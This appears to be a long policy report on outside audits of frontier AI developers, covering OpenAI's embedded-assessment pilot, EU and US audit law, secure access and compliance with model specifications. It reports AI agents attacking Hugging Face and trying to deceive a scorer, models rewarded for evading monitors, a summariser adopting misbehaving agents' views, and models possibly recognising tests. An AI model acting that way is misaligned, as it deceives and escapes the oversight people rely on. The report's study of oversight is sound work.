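OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with a different task:

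- **Apollo Research** is studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It has six people and four months.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run to date that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI chose the run, and METR can set its own priorities within it. METR has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring.
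- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend). This pilot lasts six weeks.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal activity of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the role to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is still an awkward choice of auditor because it might one day sell itself to OpenAI.

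The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI reviews and approves |
| Duration | Ongoing, from October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Systems open to them | Internal tools and systems, almost as for Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning text; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
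| Questions | Safety commitments, incidents, and the alignment of models and training, under Amodei's pledge | Four agreed claims about models undermining control | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Redaction | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
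| Conflicts of interest | No shares in Anthropic, no financial or operational dependence | Disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods | The same, and OpenAI screens the staff |
| Can disclose | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and refused statements affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI granted or refused, and the effect on the conclusions |

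OpenAI is not paying Transluce for the pilot, though it covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. The lack of payment removes one source of pressure, but Transluce still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because the details of the larger assessment are not final.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report.

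Transluce will report its working conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions of outside evaluations. Readers need such a standard because researchers use terms such as "grey-box" differently and a company can call almost any visit "embedded". If every evaluator reported its conditions under the same headings, readers could compare a six-week pilot at OpenAI with an assessment at Anthropic. However, an evaluator that fully reports poor conditions may still have to work under them.

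The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most restrictive term in Transluce's agreement. METR's spring pilot was about such models. Most of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident also ran on an unreleased model, so under Transluce's terms an evaluator who had spotted the problem beforehand could have told OpenAI and the board committee, but not the public. Telling the committee may be enough if it acts on what it reads, but outsiders would have no way of knowing whether it had.

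### Apollo's terms

Apollo's agreement covers what an evaluator can publish more carefully. Apollo plans two reports, the first on the incentives that training creates and the second on testing, internal use and detection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the pilot, and calls this "meta-transparency".

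OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a finding to be redacted just because it is unfavourable. Suppose Apollo found that one set of training exercises had rewarded a model for evading its monitors. OpenAI could have the exercises and transcripts redacted if they revealed how it trains models. Apollo could still publish the conclusion and explain that the main evidence for it had been redacted.

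The limit on OpenAI's reasons for redacting will be difficult to enforce. Nearly everything about an unreleased model is confidential, and the most damaging details are often the most specific, so OpenAI could usually give a legitimate reason for removing them. Apollo is better protected by its right to tell readers how a redaction affects the conclusions. If Apollo had to say that the evidence for all twenty strong findings in a report had been redacted, readers could suspect that OpenAI was hiding something.

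A stricter rule applies to conversations with OpenAI's employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

For example, an engineer might mention that a monitoring system had been off for a week. The engineer might be mistaken, or might know about only one of several systems, so OpenAI could reasonably want confirmation before Apollo publishes the claim. Apollo could ask OpenAI for an attestation, or look for a gap in the monitoring records. But OpenAI also controls access to the records. If it refused both requests, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something relevant to the assessment, which is much less informative than reporting that nobody had monitored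 the agents for a week.

The rule also covers knowledge that tends not to be written down. An AI company's staff may know why a decision was made, or which warnings their colleagues took seriously, without any document to prove it. An evaluator can still use conversations with staff to decide where to look. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak with. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who wanted to raise a concern without the company's knowledge would therefore have to go elsewhere.

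### Does the pilot meet OpenAI's pledge?

Altman had promised employee-like access at OpenAI, but Transluce, one of the company's assessors, denies having it. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had also said the terms fell below its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees point out what outsiders have overlooked, and that nobody would call someone an employee if they had no Slack access and could discuss work only with approved colleagues.

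OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and there is a procedure for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was providing deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing the ones most important to the claims under assessment. This is a reasonable way to run a first trial, and it is more than OpenAI had to offer. It still differs from what Altman promised, because an assessor with a list of approved systems and people is much less likely than an employee to stumble on a problem that nobody thought to put in the scope.

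Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But he notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which made the company seem to be retreating to the weaker commitment. He hopes the pilot will be a step towards the stronger one.

Three former members of OpenAI's safety staff, whom the company dismissed in the autumn, have since said they worry that it is abandoning its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he described Altman's pledge as "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He believes that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access, rather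 than being hired for a specific job. OpenAI maintains that the pilot is a beginning and that it will expand the arrangement. The dismissals don't prove that OpenAI opposes embedded evaluation, and people whom a company has just dismissed may judge it harshly. But Korbak knows better than most what outside investigators need from OpenAI, and the terms of the pilot support his criticism.

A dispute over the scope of Apollo's assessment became public in early December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions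 while the two sides were still talking.

Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement, since OpenAI had always described the assessment as having stages. But the access Meinke describes would be too little for the agreed task. Apollo was to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
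3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect it.

Records from one part of one model's training could help Apollo assess the first claim, but only for that model. Apollo could learn almost nothing from them about the third claim, which concerns what models did after OpenAI deployed them. In its announcement, OpenAI had promised monitoring systems and flagged behaviour as well as training records. Nightingale concluded that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, that it had announced less than Altman had pledged, and that Apollo could not assess the four claims with the access offered.

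### What still depends on the developer's consent

Both companies chose their evaluators, and neither was obliged to have any. OpenAI also approves individual assessors, selects the systems they see, and decides whether to grant further requests and whether an employee's remark can become publishable evidence. Anthropic has opened more of its systems, so METR's team depends less on its consent from day to day. But Anthropic could decline to continue the arrangement, and it decided how much of METR's November evidence readers could see. The European Commission's trustee was in a stronger position during his appointment, because Microsoft could dispute his findings but could not dismiss him.

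The evaluators do have some control over what they publish. METR released its main conclusions about Anthropic's risks even when it disagreed with the company, and Apollo and Transluce have editorial control over their reports apart from the agreed restrictions. The right to disclose what a company withheld is especially valuable because it discourages secrecy. A company could have left METR's spring pilot without anyone hearing about it, but in the current pilot Transluce will report any request that OpenAI refuses.

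Even this right depends on an evaluator's willingness to use it. Meinke's public complaint drew attention to Apollo's restricted access within three weeks of the announcement, long before Apollo could have published a report. It also annoyed OpenAI, which was deciding how much more access to give Apollo. METR has admitted to softening its conduct for the sake of such relationships, and a company could replace an evaluator that objects too often. Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating on 5 December.

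## Legal duties to document models and admit auditors

Apollo could only negotiate or complain in public when OpenAI offered it less access than it wanted. A law can give outsiders a right to examine a model and penalise a company that refuses. How much this helps depends on who holds the right, what the company has to hand over, and who decides whether that is enough. In December 2026 the European Union had the strongest powers of this kind, but a regulator held them, and independent auditors had no such right of their own.

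### Documents and access under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models that companies place on the EU market. Article 53 requires developers to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Annex XI sets out the minimum contents:

- **The model:** its intended tasks, architecture, number of weights, types of input and output, release date, licence and acceptable uses.
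- **Training:** the methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the developer meant the model to optimise.
- **Data:** its type and origin, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned it, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias.
- **Resources:** the computing power, training time and energy.

The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must also describe their safety tests and results, any attempts to make the model misbehave, and any fine-tuning. Article 55 requires them to reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

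An official can therefore ask for facts, such as a model's size, that researchers have had to estimate through APIs. The public does not see the documentation, but the developer must publish a separate summary of the training data.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights, but "other technical means" seems broad enough to cover white-box work.

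The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts have the legal basis that Microsoft's monitoring trustee lacked.

The Commission judges whether a company has supplied enough, and the company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts. A company that refuses access or gives misleading answers faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

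The Act is weaker on models that never reach customers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. But the developer's duties depend on placing a model on the market, and the Act exempts much of the research and testing that comes first. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, so OpenAI could have argued that the Commission had no right to examine it.

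### How the Commission has used its powers

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says the Office was very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

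Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the companies. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put their number in the dozens. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

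When a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not publicly reported using any of these stronger powers, or evaluating a model under Article 92. Asking for documents first is sensible, since insufficient information is one of the Act's grounds for an evaluation. But nobody will know how much access to a model the Commission can get until it demands access and a company grants or contests it.

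### What counts as "appropriate" access

Outside evaluators have to rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Others, such as Meta, which refused to sign, have to show compliance another way.

Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models with systemic risk before release, and to give them appropriate access, information and time. Signatories can skip the outside tests only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

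Under the Code, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. These standards differ greatly, and the company initially chooses between them. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching their three proposed access levels to the type of release. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access would suit a model with a large jump in ability, and white-box access would suit a step change or a release that depends on the test results. This would give the AI Office a standard to measure a company against. However, a company may not know how large a jump is until the model has been tested, and a minor update can introduce a serious fault.

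The Code is more specific about what happens after release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, for example by suing them or closing their accounts over their findings. A company can't normally delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days after learning of it. These protections are close to the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues asked for in 2024. But the company still decides which applicants to accept, using criteria it publishes.

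### American laws and proposals

The American measures differ mainly in whether they require an outside audit.

| Measure | Main duties | Outside audit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | Not required | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Not required | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
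| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to the other two states | Every year from 2028 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | National rules on transparency, risk assessment and incident reports | Required | A bill in the House of Representatives |
| White House accord | Internal controls and oversight by the board | Promised | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 |

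SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also say how they use outside evaluators, though a company that used none could comply by saying so. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Lawmakers considered requiring annual outside audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement before the bill passed.

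SB 53 still contains two rules that are useful to auditors. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their models internally, a use the EU Act may not cover. A company that redacts a published document must also keep the original for five years and describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material. METR and Apollo had to negotiate for the right to tell readers about redactions, whereas SB 53 requires the company to disclose them, though only in its own documents.

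Whether an incident must be reported depends heavily on definitions. Under SB 53, one kind of critical incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke such deception. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test of their hacking ability and were trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that qualifies, and the developer decides first. An outside auditor could question the decision, but only after learning of the incident.

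New York's law is similar but has a shorter deadline for reports. The Paypers, a news site, reported in November that the state had opened registration for large developers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

### Annual audits in Illinois

The law firm Morrison Foerster described SB 315 in July as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. From 2028, these developers will be breaking the law if they operate without an outside auditor. This removes a weakness of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, under which neither company had to admit anyone.

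The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors can see. An auditor could find that a company's written procedures match its framework without ever querying a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have entitled auditors to whatever unredacted material they needed. An auditor in Illinois will need at least that, as well as the ability to speak to staff and test the models, to judge whether the procedures work.

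Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how thorough an audit was. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At the second, auditors see more unpublished information and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Clean audits of two Illinois developers could therefore support very different conclusions. Requiring auditors to state the level would at least let readers distinguish between such audits.

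Annual audits are also better suited to a company's procedures for handling alerts, which may change little in a year, than to its models, since it may release several in that time. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic audits of the parts that change slowly with automatic monitoring, and with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that inspects American accounting firms, because an auditor who depends on a company for fees has a reason to be lenient.

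### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could replace these state rules before Illinois holds its first audit. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), covering transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. It would have required audits of the largest developers twice a year and suspended state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group had complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

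On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, a separate bill drawn from that draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its five original cosponsors include Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin. Requirements would vary with the size of the developer, and the sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ from state to state.

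OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A large developer would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, so OpenAI's support doesn't show whether the audits would be weak or strong. A national audit requirement would reach developers wherever they operate, and would be better than Illinois's law if it guaranteed auditors as much access, but auditors would be worse off if it guaranteed less and overrode the state's law.

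The bill has made little visible progress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The White House accord

On 29 September Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the administration now uses for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and prevent them from accessing other systems in unintended ways. An internal team, and then an outside auditor or evaluator, should check that these controls work. A committee of independent directors should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

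This structure is sensible, and its third layer commits six powerful companies in principle to outside assessment. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that putting the measures into law might eventually make sense.

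President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies can define the scope of their own oversight. OpenAI's dispute with Apollo suggests that this second problem matters more in practice. A company that wanted to look responsible would probably hire an auditor voluntarily, but it could still limit the audit to narrow questions.

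Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a company's controls could later assess them. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule that favoured them, but her example describes a real gap.

The accord is separate from an executive order of June 2026, under which the federal government can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that developers take part voluntarily. The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework's standards and procedures, while accepting that parts might have to stay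 secret. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A government examiner doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill, but may face political pressure.

### How the EU gives researchers access to platforms

The EU already has a procedure that settles who qualifies as an independent outsider. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers access to the internal data of very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It was written for services such as Facebook and TikTok, so it doesn't entitle anyone to test a closed AI model. The procedure for unpublished data opened in October 2025:

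1. **Application.** Researchers describe their project and the data they need. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and promise to publish their results free of charge. The project has to concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children's health, or the platform's efforts to reduce them.
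2. **Vetting.** The national regulator where the platform has its European headquarters, often Ireland, decides whether the application meets the conditions. It has 80 working days.
3. **Request.** If it approves, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data and specifies how, for example in a secure environment that researchers can't copy files from.
4. **Objection.** The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It also has to propose another way of meeting the request.
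5. **Decision.** The regulator has 15 days to rule on the objection. A platform that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Much of this arrangement could work for AI auditors. The platform does not choose the researchers or their questions, and it cannot refuse access simply by citing trade secrets.

The early results are mostly about public data, such as posts that anyone can read, which Article 40 lets qualified researchers collect without this vetting. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made access to public data too burdensome, leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA, including obstructing such research, for example through terms of service that prohibited researchers from collecting public data automatically. The Commission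 is therefore willing to enforce the right, but the case against X took two years from opening to fine, which is too slow for researchers who want to study an election as it happens.

Speed would matter even more for AI, because a developer may have replaced the model after eighty working days, which is about four months. A fixed request for data would also work poorly for an audit, because auditors often don't know what to ask for until they have started. The METR and Redwood investigators asked OpenAI for more records several times in six days. A regulator could address both problems by approving auditors in advance, letting them pursue any question within an agreed subject, and keeping the formal procedure for disputes.

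### Trade secrets, leaks and secure access

Developers have serious reasons to be careful. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards, and the developer could never get them back. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven kinds of security risk from outside evaluations:

- theft of the model
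- reconstruction of its abilities from what the evaluator learns
- tampering with the model
- ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the evaluation should have ended

The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Some of them came from AI companies, and Google supported the project, so the report represents the developers' worries well. But it also concludes that outside evaluation is essential and that poorly understood risks are hindering it.

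Charnock and colleagues add that an auditor who works for several companies could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Staff also have to spend time arranging access, and some companies lack people with the experience to do it safely. If the law has a regulator collect documents from every developer, the regulator's computers also become an attractive target for hackers. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, but that would do little to help developers after a break-in.

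The risks vary greatly with the kind of access. Interviewing staff about an alert exposes no weights, but an auditor who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters may learn how to defeat them. Hurel and colleagues therefore rate six types of access against each risk and assign the precautions to the developer, the evaluator or both. They recommend giving evaluators only the access a task requires, for a limited time.

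Other industries already use many of the precautions that Charnock and colleagues suggest. Auditors can work in supervised document rooms, on accounts that expire automatically and log every file they open. Companies can screen auditors and hold them to confidentiality agreements. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues would let only part of the audit team read it on the company's premises, or have an AI system summarise it. Reading the original is safer for the audit, because an auditor who sees only a summary couldn't tell if it was slanted. GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries at OpenAI sometimes adopted the misbehaving agents' point of view.

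The "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues described would keep the weights with the developer. Suppose an auditor wants to check a model's internal activity for signs of deception in 10,000 conversations. The auditor writes a program to do this and sends it to the developer, which checks that the program will not copy the weights, runs it on its own computers, and returns 10,000 scores. A competitor could learn very little from those scores. The developer can also limit how many results it releases, because Carlini and colleagues showed that enough precise outputs can reveal part of a model.

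This arrangement protects the developer better than the auditor, who has to trust that the developer ran the program on the right model and returned the true scores. Secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a processor that can prove what code they ran, could reduce the need for trust. So could zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data used. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large calculations. For now, an auditor can sit in the room while the program runs and include some conversations whose scores are already known.

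The security argument is strongest against sending weights or large collections of documents to outsiders. It is much weaker against letting a few screened auditors work on the developer's premises, because many employees already have similar access. Anthropic admitted six METR staff on nearly the same terms as its own risk team, which suggests that at least one developer considers the extra risk manageable.

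## What carries over from software, and where models differ from file formats

Secure access would let an auditor examine a model without being able to copy it. The auditor would still need a way to judge whether the model behaves acceptably, including in untested situations. People who reverse-engineered software had an easier version of this problem, as the table shows. Brundage and colleagues compare AI audits with financial audits and product testing, not with reverse engineering, so the table's judgements are an interpretation of the cases, not published findings.

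| | IBM PC BIOS | Sega Genesis | Microsoft's server protocols | Closed frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful copy in hand | Yes, with the code printed in a manual | Yes, from a shop | Yes | No, it runs on the developer's computers |
| Size of the interface | A few dozen services | A small part of each game | Thousands of pages of documents | Anything a user can type, and every tool the model can use |
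| Repeatable behaviour | Yes | Yes | Nearly always | Answers usually vary |
| Test of success | Existing programs run | The game runs | Windows PCs work with the rival's server | None that can rule out a hidden fault |
| Stability of versions | Fixed in each machine | Fixed once sold | Microsoft releases new versions, but outsiders can keep old ones | The developer can change or withdraw a version at any time |
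| Referee with power to compel | None, but IBM had published the code | None; a court only permitted the reverse engineering | European Commission and a US court | European Commission, which has not publicly reported testing a model |

A developer could keep a fixed version of a model on its own computers for an auditor to use, and a regulator could require it to. An auditor who controls how the model picks words can make its answers much more repeatable. But the interface would still be enormous and the auditor would have no clear test of success, because both problems come from how developers build models.

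### Why a model has no complete description

When someone ticks "Keep With Next" in Word, the program stores a value in the file. A programmer at Microsoft chose that value and wrote the code that reads it and moves the paragraph. Even if nobody has documented the rule, it exists in the code, so someone with the code can find the relevant lines and write down every case they cover. This may take years, as it did for Microsoft's server protocols, but the task is finite.

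A model's refusal to help plan a burglary has a different origin:

1. Engineers choose the training text, the examples of good answers and the method of scoring.
2. Training adjusts the weights to improve the scores. No engineer writes a rule about burglary into them.
3. The finished weights determine how likely the model is to give each possible answer to any prompt, including prompts that nobody has thought of. But the engineers can't read those answers off the weights. They have to run the model and see what it does.
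4. They test some prompts, use further training to correct the failures they find, and test again.

The developer therefore learns about its own model largely by testing it, as an outsider would, though with better access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own models work, and that "they are right to be concerned".

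Anthropic's later publications fit his description. In the summer of 2026 its researchers ran simulations on models from six companies, including Anthropic, and reported the behaviours they could "discover" when they actively looked for serious misconduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's safety tests, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The company had previously called it very low, but became less certain after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. With a complete description of its models, it could have known about that behaviour before the incidents.

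This limits what a legal order can achieve. The European Commission could make Microsoft describe its protocols because Microsoft could find the answers in its own code. No AI developer could obey an order to describe everything its model will do. A regulator can still demand existing evidence, such as test results and training records, or access to the model itself.

### Model specifications and constitutions

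OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, covers, among other things, how a model should resolve conflicting instructions and what it must refuse to do. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, concentrates on the values and judgement the company wants Claude to have.

Neither document is a specification in the way the BIOS's was. A programmer could build a working screen routine from a few lines of description, but nobody could build GPT-5 from the Model Spec. The two kinds of document also serve different purposes. Rivals had to match what a Windows server actually did, so any mismatch with Microsoft's documentation was an error in the documentation. OpenAI normally treats a mismatch between a model and the Model Spec as an error in the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the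 Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and says the company usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models.

OpenAI gives four reasons why its models don't fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind a revision, may accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec, and can't cover every situation that users create. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. A better-written Spec would do little about the last two problems.

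In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and it acknowledges that this comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". That may be the right choice for users, but it makes an auditor's work harder. Auditors can check whether a model ever breaks a rule against helping to build a biological weapon, but they might reasonably disagree about whether it showed good judgement.

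The published documents are also incomplete. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that its public version may omit some details, though it is consistent with the company's intentions. Askell and colleagues wrote Anthropic's constitution for its general-access models, and acknowledge that some specialised models do not fully fit it. An auditor therefore can't assume it covers an experimental model that Anthropic uses only internally.

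### How far models depart from them

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* found that newer models broke their developers' written rules much less often in tests. The paper divided the constitution into 205 testable statements and the Model Spec into 197, then used an AI auditor to put models under pressure in long conversations. In the Claude family, violations of the constitution fell from 15.0% with Sonnet 4 to 2.0% with Sonnet 4.6. In the GPT family, violations of the Model Spec fell from 11.7% with GPT-4o to 3.6% with GPT-5.2. But the paper leaves open whether the newer models really behaved better or had become better at recognising a test.

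OpenAI's own researchers found lower compliance even though they used easier tests. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 short prompts, mostly about everyday situations, and found that GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The results were most likely worse because they defined failure more strictly. An AI grader scored each answer from 1 to 7, and they counted anything below 6 as non-compliant, so a mediocre answer could fail without being harmful. They warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously. An auditor who reported only that a model was "87% compliant" would therefore tell readers very little.

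The wording of a specification can also mislead whoever applies it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested 16 models with prompts based on their developers' published principles. It began with the undemanding standard that a company's model should follow the company's principles when judged by another copy of itself. Anthropic's model met this standard about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

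But some of the failures were doubtful. Under one statement in the Model Spec, models should help prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice and disclaim expertise. The AI judges followed this wording and marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR on someone who needed it, although the advice could have saved a life.

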